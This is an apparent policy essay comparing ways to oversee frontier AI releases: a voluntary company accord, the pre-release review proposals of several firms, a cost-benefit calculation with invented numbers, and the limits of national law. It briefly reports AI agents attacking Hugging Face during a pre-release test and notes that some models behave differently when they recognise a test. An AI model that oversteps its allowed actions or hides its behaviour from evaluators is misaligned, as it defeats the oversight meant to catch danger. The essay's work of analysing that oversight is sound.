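Suppose an auditor tells the board committee that a model's biological safeguards don't work. Under the accord, the committee should make sure the company fixes them, but if the directors decide the problem is tolerable, the company can release the model the next day. An audit under state law could end much the same way if the company changed its framework first. This is one reason some want stronger powers. Sanger observes that drug companies can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify its own planes, and that AI companies need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models they build in it.

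The companies disagree with one another about this. Pielemeier and colleagues compared their policy statements:

| Company | Before a powerful model's release | Who outside the company could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency can test the model | The agency, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses the model | The regulator |
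| OpenAI | An enlarged federal centre tests models | Not stated |
| Google | The company certifies the model itself to a new industry body | Nobody, at least not at their discretion |
| Meta | Officials get partly trained models and technical help during training | Nobody |

The agency Anthropic proposes would have the clearest power. OpenAI would build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing body, but Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI's proposal does not address whether the centre should be able to halt a release. Without that power, the centre could publish an alarming result but could not stop the model from going on sale.

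The industry would fund Google's proposed body, the Federal AI Regulation Organization, and the government would supervise it. Developers would certify any model "significantly more capable" than earlier ones to the organization before releasing it. Audit firms would check each company yearly, at first mostly on whether it had followed its own process. Lawfare argues for a similar system based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' self-regulatory body. That authority can fine or expel a broker. Under Google's proposal, the company with the most to gain from a release would certify its own model, so much would depend on the penalty for a false certificate.

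Meta rejects review before release, and Mark Zuckerberg says the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. One real advantage of his alternative is that officials would see a model while the company is still training it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model, so an agency that could block only releases would not have prevented the attack. Preventing another one would require power over training and testing as well, or at least someone inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos asks who would select them.

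Some bills would pause or ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The Future of Life Institute's public statement of October 2025 called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Tests could show that a model is superintelligent only after a company had built it, so officials would have to limit something they can see in advance, such as computation. That limit would become outdated in the same way as the thresholds in today's laws.

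A less drastic Senate bill, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would forbid companies to release advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Companies that broke this rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The revenue Anthropic reported in May 2026 works out to about $129 million a day, so a court would have to fine such a company well above the minimum to make it stop.

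### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Under the accord, the company decides whether a model is safe enough, while under Anthropic's proposal an agency can overrule that decision. The company has more evidence because it has watched the model for months, whereas an agency might have a few weeks and can see only what the company shows it. The Los Angeles Times contributor warns that a review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none, since everyone relaxes once the model has passed.

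Deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes more than technical knowledge, because it means weighing the benefits to some people against the danger to others. A Los Angeles Times columnist quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Perhaps it should, but OpenAI's engineers have no special expertise in how much harm other people should accept. According to Lawfare, 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress is slower. This is a good reason to let a public body set the acceptable level of risk, though it doesn't show that the same body would be good at measuring risk.

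Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* suggests a way to get some of that skill. Trump's June order provides for a government benchmark for determining when a model crosses a dangerous threshold in cybersecurity, and the article argues that the review should become mandatory. A benchmark for one danger is more believable than a general judgment of "safe". A cybersecurity benchmark wouldn't help much with biology, though, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

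### How fast, and at what cost?

Companies can act fastest. OpenAI could stop a training run as soon as it noticed the problem in September 2026, without asking anyone. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* says a coordinated government response came roughly two months after the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Whole systems of regulation take longer. The Los Angeles Times column notes that doctors identified black lung among coal miners in the mid-19th century, and federal oversight of the dust began in 1969.

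A company's ability to stop a release quickly helps only if the company wants to stop. If the law requires approval before release, the model stays off the market while officials review it, so a slow agency is safe but expensive. If the agency must approve any model it can't prove dangerous within 30 days, the company is delayed less, but the public takes on more of the risk.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a mistake might cost. Suppose one new model in 50 would cause $100 billion in damage. An agency's tests catch 90% of dangerous models but also fail 10% of safe ones, and a model that fails is delayed by 90 days while the company fixes it. If the model would have raised the company's annual revenue of $47 billion by 5%, the delay costs about $580 million in sales.

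Out of 50 models, the agency wrongly delays about five, at a total cost of $2.8 billion. It also has a 90% chance of catching the one dangerous model, which prevents $90 billion in expected damage. The policy is therefore worth having even though more than four in five of the agency's decisions to block are mistakes. If a dangerous model would do only $1 billion in damage, the agency does more harm than good. The costs and benefits are equal when the damage would be about $3.2 billion.

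So even if officials would often block safe models, that alone doesn't show they shouldn't have the power. Much depends on the likelihood and severity of the disaster, and people who want less law usually rate one or the other lower than people who want more. The sales figure also leaves out what customers lose when a useful model comes late. If counting that loss made each delay ten times as costly, the break-even point would rise to about $32 billion, still far below the damage from a serious pandemic.

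Mistakes under self-regulation do less harm at first, because companies aren't ordered to delay safe models. But when a company wrongly releases a dangerous model, some of the people harmed had no say in the decision.

### Developers a law can't reach

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that no single country can limit which AI capabilities exist, since researchers publish the knowledge and anyone can buy the computing power. He thinks that people who want to regulate development often make their proposals seem more credible by associating them with rules on how people use AI, which are much easier to enforce.

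This objection is weaker if the foreign developer sells its model in Europe or the United States, because the local law can apply to those sales. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members to let companies into their combined markets only after testing and an independent audit. Acting together matters because no country could easily give up the best models alone, while a developer could hardly afford to lose all of these countries as customers.

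If a developer publishes a model's weights for free, the threat of losing access to a market is much weaker. A country can forbid its own companies to host the model, but people will still download it. And if a foreign government trains a model and uses it in secret, other countries' domestic laws cannot constrain it.

Open-weight models are estimated to trail the best closed ones by about four months, which suggests roughly how long a block can help. If American officials hold back a model for 90 days because it finds flaws in banking software, the banks have 90 days to repair them before anyone can use the model. If officials hold it back for a year, an equally capable open model may appear after four months, and the other eight months would protect much less. A temporary block is therefore easier to justify than a national ban. The same estimate partly supports Zuckerberg's worry, since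 a month's delay would use up a quarter of a four-month lead if rivals kept going. But nobody knows whether four months is typical for dangerous abilities, which developers may not release openly.

The accord has the same problem, because all six signatories are American and a foreign developer is no more bound by their promises than by California's law. This is a reason not to expect too much from any single country, and a reason for agreements between governments. Anthropic suggests one with China, like the old arms control treaties, to slow AI systems that improve themselves. In September 2026 more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. According to The Standard, the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not sign, so the countries with the most important developers were missing.

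### Do modest rules lead to stronger ones?

The accord's signatories wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. According to the National Law Review, the accord could become a starting point for legislation. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew they would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. The order, which Trump later revoked, set up an institute to test models. California's disclosure law also came before Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act, which borrowed much of the California law's text.

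Other people support self-regulation because they expect it to prevent stronger rules. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says that when an industry regulates itself effectively, "the threat of external regulation correspondingly diminishes". The article presents this as a reason for companies to cooperate. As with the voluntary pollution cuts that Maxwell and his co-authors modelled, exchanging self-regulation for a lower threat of regulation is fair only if outsiders can tell how much the companies have done.

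The Los Angeles Times contributor sees a different danger, which is that the American government seems to have lost the ability to make AI companies afraid of it. Industries such as finance and aviation police themselves partly because they fear something worse from the government. In that case, there would be no stronger rules for modest ones to replace, and the modest ones might be the only rules available for some years.

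History doesn't settle whether a modest law helps or hinders a later one, because that depends on the modest law's terms. Preemption is the clearest example. As the Institute for Security and Technology describes it, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would turn the laws of California, New York and Illinois into a federal standard and then override state laws. If Congress did that, states might no longer be able to add a power to block releases. If Congress instead set the same duties as a federal minimum, states could still add that power.

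A modest rule should also be judged by what it lets outsiders learn, because a legislator who wants to replace a weak audit with a strong one needs to show what the weak one missed. State laws require companies to publish their frameworks, so critics can at least quote the vague parts. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish an audit, so a company could advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. Trump's task force, created on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days later, on 1 February 2027. That is a day after the companies' last deadline, so its members could ask to see the auditors' contracts and the new standards before they recommend whether to turn the accord into law.
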